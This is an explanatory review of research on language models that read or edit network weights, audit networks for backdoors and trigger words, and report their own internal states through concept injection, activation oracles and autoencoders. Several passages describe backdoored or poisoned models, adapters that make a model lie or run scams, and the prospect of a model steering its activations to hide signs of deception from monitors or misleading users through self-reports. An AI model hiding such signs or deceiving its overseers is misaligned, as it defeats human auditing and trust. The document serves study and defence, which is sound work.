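The largest test so far is WEBench, from *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026). It has 210 kinds of task on small networks, such as merging two networks into one or finding the highest value a network can output. Astra could write Python programs to analyse the weights, but it could run a network at most 50 times and wasn't allowed to train one or fit its answer to a network's outputs. It succeeded in 1,218 of 1,461 attempts (83 per cent).

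| What determines the right answer | Passed | Attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights alone | 448 | 448 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 | 271 |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra doesn't see | 514 | 742 |

One task in the first row is to find the maximum of a network with six layers and 12 inputs, along with the inputs that produce it. The answer follows from the weights, and Astra got every such question right. Finding a network's maximum can be extremely hard, but these networks were small and Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had a valid answer to each question. Some of Astra's methods were elegant, such as using the Chinese remainder theorem to build networks that count. The theorem lets several small counters replace a large one. Counters that track the remainders after dividing by 3, 5 and 7 can together tell apart 105 different totals.

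In the last row, the weights determine how the network would classify any photograph, but not which photographs it will be given. For instance, Astra might have to repair a classifier that was trained further on wrongly labelled pictures, and then be scored on new pictures. This missing information doesn't explain Astra's failures, because Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a failure only where they had shown that a method within the rules could pass. In five of the groups of tasks where Astra failed, programs of 2 to 30 lines pass most of the attempts. Astra typically made the mistake of assuming something without checking it, such as that two networks with similar weights behave alike.

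Astra's overall score is slightly high because it excludes 149 failed attempts for which nobody had demonstrated a permitted solution. Including them would lower the score to 76 per cent. The perfect score is also weaker evidence about trained networks than it seems, since all but two of the 243 failures involved trained weights. A newer version, Astra 6.2, did much better than the original in 30 attempts at tasks that were hardest for the original.

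*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes language models with up to seven billion weights, and scores on it are lower. Its 42 tasks fall into five groups and are scored from 0 to 1, with deductions for damage to a network's other abilities.

| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a network without running it | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing a fault | 0.404 | 0.571 |
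| Telling impossible edits from hard ones | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing a network from scratch | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

GPT-6.1-sol attempted only nine of the 13 repair tasks. The scores are lower bounds, because runs that an automatic check flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until someone reviews them. On impossible edits, the Claude models did about as well as random guessing. An edit can uncover a skill a model already has by stopping it from looping, but a small edit can't supply knowledge the model never learned. Claude couldn't tell from the weights whether a model had the skill or lacked the knowledge.

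How well models can repair language models depends on how much they may experiment. Marasini and colleagues conclude that they can't yet do it well, but in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) let four leading models run a small language model up to 50 times. The small model couldn't do a simple task, such as producing a word's opposite, without examples in its prompt. The leading models were given 16 examples of the task and edited the small model's weights so that it could do the task without any in its prompt. The edits they finished brought it to around 90 per cent accuracy, about the same as putting the examples in the prompt.

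The editors usually ran the small model with and without the examples, measured how its activations differed, and wrote that difference into the weights. So they learned what to change from an experiment rather than from the weight file. The edits also depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers rephrased the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy after one editor's changes fell to 13 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when the examples were in the prompt.

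### Teaching a model to read weights

All of these models learned whatever they know about weights from general training. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model specifically to read weights. As a simple first test of whether it could read them at all, they asked it to work out what a tiny network would output for a given input. The tiny network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with about 2,000 weights. The language model reading it was an open model with three billion weights.

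1. **Putting the weights in.** Kabra and colleagues cut the tiny network's tables of weights into rows and fed each row to the reader as if it were a word, with a label for the table it came from. The reader saw a different network at every training step, so it couldn't memorise the answers.
2. **Learning one operation.** Most of a network's work consists of dot products, which multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the results. The dot product of (2, 3) and (4, 1) is 8 + 3 = 11. For about 2,000 training steps the reader was right 10 per cent of the time, which is chance. Around step 2,200 its accuracy jumped to about 92 per cent.
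3. **Trying a whole block at once.** The next task combined several dot products with other operations in between. The reader had to produce the result in a single pass, without intermediate steps, and its accuracy stuck at 45 per cent.
4. **Finding the cause.** The block adds a correction to its input and passes on the total. Someone who ignores the correction, and therefore all the block's weights, still gets 45.1 per cent right. The reader had found this shortcut and never learned to use the weights.
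5. **Splitting up the work.** Kabra and colleagues then used five passes of the reader, one for each multiplication by a table of weights. Ordinary code carried out the steps in between and passed the results along. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99.0 per cent.

The reader could therefore access the information in the weights but couldn't chain the operations in one pass. This fits the other tests, in which models calculate well on one layer but make mistakes across several. The method was meant to show that a language model can learn to use weights it has never seen. It is an impractical way to run a network, since a few lines of code would do that exactly.

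### Looking for backdoors

Kabra and colleagues hoped that such a reader could find backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. They trained a second version to answer questions about harmless oddities in networks, such as neurons that never respond. Its training data included no networks with backdoors. They combined its answers about each new network into a suspicion score.

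For one common type of backdoor, a network with a backdoor scored higher than a clean one in 93 per cent of pairs. Across four types, including some designed to evade detection, it did so in 81 per cent. The reader did well above chance on all four types, whereas a simple statistical test did slightly better than the reader on the easiest type but no better than chance on two others.

The reader is still far from usable as a backdoor detector. At a setting that caught 94 per cent of the networks with the common backdoor, it also flagged 20 per cent of the clean ones. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, about 95 per cent of the networks it flagged would be clean. Starting from the reader that had learned to simulate networks made detection worse overall.

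Goworek and colleagues used Astra to try the same kind of audit on larger models. Astra could open the weight files but not run code. In each test it examined two language models with 190 million weights, one of which produced gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger word.

When the poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training, Astra picked the right model 10 times out of 10. It found a few tokens, rare in normal text, that had clearly been trained in one model but not in the other. It took these tokens to be the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. When the poisoning came at the end of training, Astra was right 7 times out of 10. Random guessing would do at least that well 17 per cent of the time.

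The team also gave Astra pairs of adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. In 23 of 32 cases, it picked out the adapter that made a model lie or run scams. It did no better than chance when one of the adapters hid a backdoor. It never identified a trigger or described the harmful behaviour in these tests, so a developer could at best use it to find out which adapter to distrust.

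### Models that describe their own fine-tuning

A model can also report on changes to its own weights without seeing them as numbers. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) developed Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method for models that have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrow set of examples. They made 4,760 altered versions of a model, each fine-tuned to favour a hidden topic. One version kept bringing up basketball, but only when the user's message began with a particular code.

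The researchers then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these versions to make each version correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" when the adapter was attached. They then attached the adapter to the remaining 100 versions, whose topics were not in its training data, and asked them the same question without giving the code.

In one set of tests, the answers averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. When another model instead guessed the topic from the altered models' replies to 20 ordinary questions, its guesses scored only 1.38. The method worked nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although the adapter hadn't been trained on that type of trigger.

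The altered weights change what the model computes when it processes the question, and the adapter is trained to put that change into words, so nobody has to paste the weights into a prompt. The method's great advantage over testing is that it needs neither an outside reader nor a lucky guess at the trigger. But an adapter answers only the kind of question it was trained on. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to state the headline behind a set of news stories that a model had learned from. It did well, but an adapter trained for one of the two tasks was nearly useless for the other. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect wouldn't know which adapter to train.

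### A model that edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, models from the Qwen3.5 family could write Python code to inspect and change their own weights. Each model received its marked answers to practice maths problems and could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or look at its activations. The system blocked any form of training.

All the models had the same visible fault: many of their answers ran out of space before they finished. The model with two billion weights never made an edit. The models with four and nine billion weights added random noise to their weights, which broke them. The four-billion model eventually withdrew its edits, but the nine-billion model submitted one that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5 per cent to zero.

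The 27-billion-parameter model compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers. It first edited late layers, where the difference was largest, but this made things worse in its tests. It then slightly weakened the direction in which the two kinds of answer differed in an early layer. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

The researchers then ran eight more sessions in which the system checked each proposed edit on a reserved set of practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in five. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points on the 490 problems. Every session started from the original weights, so this gain didn't build on earlier ones.

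That edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, which affects how quickly those layers forget earlier text. Choosing it requires some knowledge of how the model works, but no reading of individual weights. It is closer to changing a setting and checking whether the model performs better. The largest model differed from the others because it measured before it changed anything and abandoned edits that failed.

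Another task depended more on inspecting the weights. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one table in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with large random numbers, and the copy then solved nothing. They told the original model only that some values were corrupt. It first guessed, wrongly, that the fault was in the earliest layers, then compared the largest weight in each of many tables with the typical one. The largest weight was 1,397 times the typical size in the damaged table, and at most about 162 times in the others.

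The model capped the extreme values in that table and in 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged table would have raised it to 55.0 per cent. The model found the fault by searching the weights, but its caution about the other tables made the repair worse. A simple script could also have found such extreme values, but someone would have had to think of looking for them.

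None of this required the editor and the edited model to be the same. The 27-billion-parameter model accessed its weights and activations through Python, as a different model with the same tools would have. It had to test its guesses about itself because it couldn't predict which edits would help.

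## Can a language model report its own internal states?

A language model computes with its activations every time it produces a word, so it might be able to report something about them without using any tools. Models readily write sentences like "I'm not sure about that" or "I was thinking of a rabbit". But the training data is full of people describing their own minds, so a model can produce such sentences whether or not they are true of it.

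### Accuracy, access and self-representation

Suppose a model says that it is thinking about bread. Someone who calls this introspection could be making any of these claims:

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The report is true | A measurement of the activations, or later behaviour, that agrees with the report |
| Privileged access | An outside observer with the same inputs and outputs couldn't have found this out as cheaply | The model does better than another model given the same text, or its report changes when only its activations change |
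| Self-representation | Some internal state stands for "I am thinking about bread", over and above the state that stands for bread | Knowledge of the mechanism, or tests on which a simpler mechanism would give different answers |

A model may describe itself accurately without having any access to its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it was trained to. Similarly, if a model says it is thinking about bread after a conversation about baking, anyone who had read the conversation could have guessed the same.

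Access doesn't guarantee self-representation either. Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that push a model to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins its answer as usual with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The report is true and depends on an internal state, but nothing in the model represented that state before the model said "love".

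*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares introspection in language models with programming. Every program uses the values in its memory, but only some programs can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. Every language model uses its activations, and the question is whether it can also obtain something like a description of them and act on that. Counting correct reports can't settle this, because a one-line rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large could be very accurate without monitoring anything as its own state.

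### Predicting its own answers

An early test of access used prediction. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour and a different model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same facts. The model predicting itself was more accurate. (Theorems about self-prediction rule out a guarantee of being right every time, so they don't conflict with this.)

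Singh and colleagues accept this as evidence of access but point out that the model may have simulated itself, by working out what it would answer and then reporting something about that answer. This doesn't require the model to represent its own states, just as a program can run another program without representing anything about it.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection. The two models had different training data and tendencies, so one may simply be a poor predictor of the other. In their own study, they compared the probabilities that models give to sentences with the models' answers about which sentences are grammatical. If a model consults its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a similar model. They found no sign of this, though the models were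 fairly small and had no special training for the task.

The dispute over sampling temperature shows how easily a language model's report can look introspective. A model gives every possible next word a probability, and a higher temperature makes its text more random by weakening its preference for the most likely words. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to judge whether its temperature was high or low. It answered correctly, which they counted as a modest kind of introspection.

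Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, then varied what the model wrote about. A model usually reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, regardless of the actual setting. Its accuracy was no better than chance or than that of another model reading the same text. The models were inferring the temperature from the style of the sentence, which any reader can do.

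### Putting a concept into the activations

Lindsey avoided this problem by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. The method is called concept injection:

1. Record the model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same request about other words. The remaining list of numbers, called a concept vector, stands for bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on some trials.
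3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Add the concept vector to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and answers it.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection, and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model can infer an injection from its own output. In one failed trial, Claude denied any injection, described its state as "typical amphitheaters", noticed that this was odd, and changed its answer.

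Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic's strongest models in mid-2025, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best injection layer and strength. None of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In one failed trial, the model reported detecting nothing after an injection of "ocean", but added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections produced garbled text. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false alarms. Models trained only to predict text did no better than chance.

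The injection might just make the model more likely to say yes. To test this, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions with the answer "no", and it didn't say yes more often. The injection might also make the model more likely to talk about a concept such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought would let it do so. Lindsey therefore told Opus 4.1 that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

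These controls support privileged access, since the text is the same with and without the injection. But they only test whether Claude detects the injection and names the concept. The experiment could not confirm Claude's added claim that a thought felt "overly intense".

In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept vector for bread to Claude's activations from before the word appeared, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. Claude therefore seems to check earlier activations when deciding whether an output was its own, and altering those activations can make this check give the wrong result.

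### Unusual, or injected?

The result of Lindsey's control for yes-answers doesn't hold for every model. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), Hahami, Sinha and Jain asked small open models questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" during an injection. The injection pushed the models towards "yes" even on these questions, so a yes to the question about injected thoughts was weak evidence that they had detected one. The researchers note that larger models may not have this problem.

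Singh and colleagues made the more general criticism that a model could do well in Lindsey's trials by noticing anything odd, because "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were either both true or both false in each trial. To separate the two claims, they added a condition in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to that concept.

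Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey had used, so they tested open ones. When the models could answer only that a concept had been injected or that nothing had happened, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B performed like Lindsey's models, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also frequently reported an injection when the prompt alone had suggested the concept. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, "someone manipulated the text". Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also passed the test with two answers and failed the one with three.

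This is good evidence that these models don't detect tampering itself. It is weaker evidence against introspection in general, because a prompt about an obsession also changes the activations. A model that reported something odd in both conditions could be right about its state and wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that knowing where a state came from is different from representing it. They conclude that the original test can't establish self-representation, but don't claim to have shown that models lack it.

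### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Their paper, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reports that the models' wrong guesses were not close to the injected concept. If a model really inspected the concept, even its wrong guesses should be close. The detection and naming rates below are averages over several injection strengths and exclude incoherent answers.

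| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the concept was.

Two more results suggest that detecting and naming are separate processes. When the injection stopped at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often as before but named the right concept much less often if the injection was into the middle or later layers. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words and right ones later, after about 43 words at one layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual and then starts generating an answer, and that the continuing injection sometimes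 leads it to produce the right word. They compare this with a well-known 1977 account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and make up the details.

Their controls gave less clear results. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29 per cent of its answers to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At those better settings it still reported its own injections more often than it made any of these other claims, which is why they conclude that the effect is real. Both researchers had also worked on the sceptical temperature study a year earlier.

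### How the detection works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) traced how Gemma3-27B detects an injected concept. The model strongly defaults to answering "no", and this default depends on a group of features the paper calls gates. An injection activates many features in the layers just after it. Each responds to certain kinds of disturbance, and together they can suppress the gates enough for the model to answer "yes". Restoring the main gates to their normal values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Naming the concept relied mostly on other parts of the network, in later layers.

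The ability to detect injections comes from training on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether there was one or not. In OLMo, an open model whose developers publish every training stage, fine-tuning on example answers didn't help. Training on pairs brought false alarms close to zero, and the model still detected some real injections.

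The usual detection rates may understate what models can do, because assistants learn to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations behind refusals, Gemma's detection rate at one strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without causing any false alarms.

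It is unclear whether this mechanism represents the model's own state. It is more complicated than a push towards "yes". For pairs of concepts that Gemma detects well, it often noticed changes in both directions between the two, which no single push could explain. But a mechanism that combines many signs of disturbance and switches off a default answer could still be an elaborate version of the one-line rule. Macar and colleagues argue that the model must at least judge whether its state fits the context. Singh and colleagues regard their work as a first step towards the kind of evidence they want.

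### Where was the change?

A model gains nothing by always saying yes when it is asked where a concept was injected. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and read the answer from the model's first output. Three open models found the right place 44 to 66 per cent of the time on average, against 10 per cent for a random choice. These rates cover only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the rates for ordinary concepts would be lower. False alarms depended heavily on the labels. When the researchers shuffled the digits that labelled the places, Llama named a place in 87 per cent of trials without an injection.

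They found one small group of components that affects whether the model reports a place at all, and one or two others that help select the place. Redirecting the latter to a different place usually changed the answer to match, so the report depends on an internal signal. Zou and colleagues count noticing an anomaly as introspection when the report depends on the internal state in this way and isn't a direct translation of it. Singh and colleagues use "introspection" for something stronger, so the two groups disagree partly about what the word means.

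The signal itself may be very easy to read. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with nine sentences on OLMo 3 32B. They compared the model's answers with those of a probe, a simple classifier trained to find the altered sentence from the activations.

| Stage of training | Probe correct | Model correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights, no training | 37.2% | not reported |
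| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

An injection leaves traces that spread through the network even if the model has learned nothing. A model that learns to report those traces hasn't necessarily gained access to anything else, such as its reasons for an answer. The model's score also depended on the injection site and fell to 37.7 per cent when Rubin and colleagues used a slightly later layer.

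However, models don't always report information that is easy to read from their internal states. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes models with an injected state representing pain. The state changed what they did, a probe could detect it where the answer formed, and the models could be trained to name it perfectly. Without that training, they reported it no more often than in matched control trials, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. A model's failure to report a state is therefore poor evidence that the state is absent.

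### Can a model control what it can't see in the text?

Neurofeedback shows people a live display of their brain activity, such as a circle that grows and shrinks, so that they can learn to change that activity. In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues adapted this to language models. They gave a model example sentences with labels calculated from its own activations, and found that it could predict the labels of new sentences and steer its activations towards a chosen label.

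However, a reader could often work out the labels from the sentences alone. If the activations mostly reflect whether a sentence describes something good or bad, a model can predict the labels from that distinction. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input words predicted one set of labels at least as well as the model did. When they based the labels on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, the model's accuracy dropped almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

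Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed the clue by keeping the text the same. The model repeated one sentence 50 times and got a score from 0 to 100 after each repetition. Its only goal was to raise the score. The score measured, for example, how positive the model's activations were, but the model wasn't told this. In other sessions, the score rewarded negative activations or was random. In one typical set of results, positivity rose over time under all three kinds of score. Across the four models and three datasets, some differences between the kinds of score were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

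Lindsey found that Claude *can* change its activations when told what to think about. If it is told to think about aquariums while copying out a sentence, the pattern for aquariums gets stronger. But reading the word in the instruction already activates the concept, and a score gives no such help. Aoki and colleagues' result is mildly reassuring for anyone who monitors activations for signs of deception, since a model that could control its activations from a score alone might learn to hide those signs. But their models had at most 70 billion weights, and much stronger ones now exist.

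### Which states can reach a report

Anthropic researchers have looked for the activations that a model is in a position to talk about. Their method, the Jacobian lens, is the subject of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations there would affect the model's final layer, at that word and all later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, J. For activations h, and leaving out some rescaling, the lens computes:

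score for each word = W × J × h

W is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into words. The highest-scoring words are the ones that h would make the model more likely to say across many contexts. The basic lens can find only concepts that fit in a single token, and it gives mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers asked Claude to think silently of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before Claude answered. When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with one for rugby, Claude said that it had been thinking of rugby. So the report depends on that pattern, as privileged access requires. Claude could also name a concept, such as lightning, after the researchers injected its pattern.

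These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's activity, and the model is much less able to report the rest. In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Someone relying on its answer would have wrongly expected it to continue in French. Normally the answer and the continuation agree, but a correct answer about the text doesn't mean the answer came from the process that writes the text.

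### Training a model to read activations

Another approach is to train a separate model to report on a model's internal states, instead of relying on the model's own report. An Activation Oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in plain English. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on a model trained to get users to guess a secret word that it never says. The oracle identified both the game and the word, "tree", from the activations.

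An activation oracle's correct answer can be misleading, because activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, and the oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) treats this as one of the main difficulties in evaluating oracles. For example, if the activations come from a conversation about forests and the oracle answers "tree", it may be giving an answer that anyone could infer from reading the conversation. Researchers can also train oracles only on questions whose answers they already know.

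Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a reader without known answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study:

1. The verbaliser receives a list of activations and writes a description in words.
2. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original activations.
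3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and corrects the reconstructor's errors.

The researchers measure the match like this:

match = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the match is 0.7. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

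A close match shows that the description carries information about these particular activations, since the reconstructor received only the description, but it doesn't show that the description is true. The two models could in principle develop a private code in which "Tuesday" means "about to rhyme with rabbit", and the match would be just as good. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. This kept the descriptions readable, although the score itself doesn't depend on readability.

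The verbaliser's descriptions can also contain false details. Given a text about a royal dynasty, it might name a king whom the text never mentions. This error barely lowers the match if the king's name leads the reconstructor to roughly the right activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were usually right about the theme, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions for several neighbouring words. A match of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variation unexplained, which could include the information an auditor most wants to find.

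The match also doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, the researchers had to change the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description (with matching changes such as carrots to cheese), turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. About half the time, Claude then ended the couplet with a rhyme that fitted the plan in the edited description.

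The method has already been useful in an audit. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had become convinced the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data where the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. References to being tested also appeared in the descriptions more often when Claude was in a test than in real use, even when Claude had written nothing about it. We would expect this pattern if the descriptions reflected a real suspicion of being tested, though nobody can directly check what the model believed.

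### Reading oneself and reading a copy

Barez and colleagues list the "privileged access hypothesis", that a model has an advantage in reading its own activations, among the core hypotheses of research on the insides of networks. The autoencoders are some evidence against a simple version of it. Before training, the verbaliser has the same weights as the model it describes, but its descriptions are nonsense because it has never received activations from a middle layer at its input, where words normally go. Sharing the model's weights is therefore not enough if the activations arrive at the wrong layer. Lindsey's experiments insert the concept vector into the layer it came from, so the later layers can already use it.

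A fairer test would compare two readers given the same training, one built from the model that produced the activations and one built from a different model. If the first did better, the reason might be only that it shares a format with the activations. Networks trained separately can use different patterns to represent bread, so a different model would first have to learn the original model's patterns. A second copy of the original model would already use those patterns, but nobody would say the copy was introspecting when it read activations from a conversation it had no part in.

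To show introspection, a model would have to report its internal states more accurately than a copy of itself could. In concept injection experiments, a model sometimes detects the injection, while a copy that receives the same text without the injection has no way to detect it. But the model has this advantage only because a researcher has altered its activations and not the copy's. In ordinary use, a copy that receives the same text has essentially the same activations, so anyone with the weights can reproduce the model's internal states and examine them with probes or a trained reader. The model's own report might save them work, but it wouldn't give them any information they couldn't get from the copy.

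A customer or another company's agent usually has no access to a model's weights and sees only its text. A self-report could then be their only source of information about the model's internal states, but they cannot check it, and the model may have reasons to mislead them.
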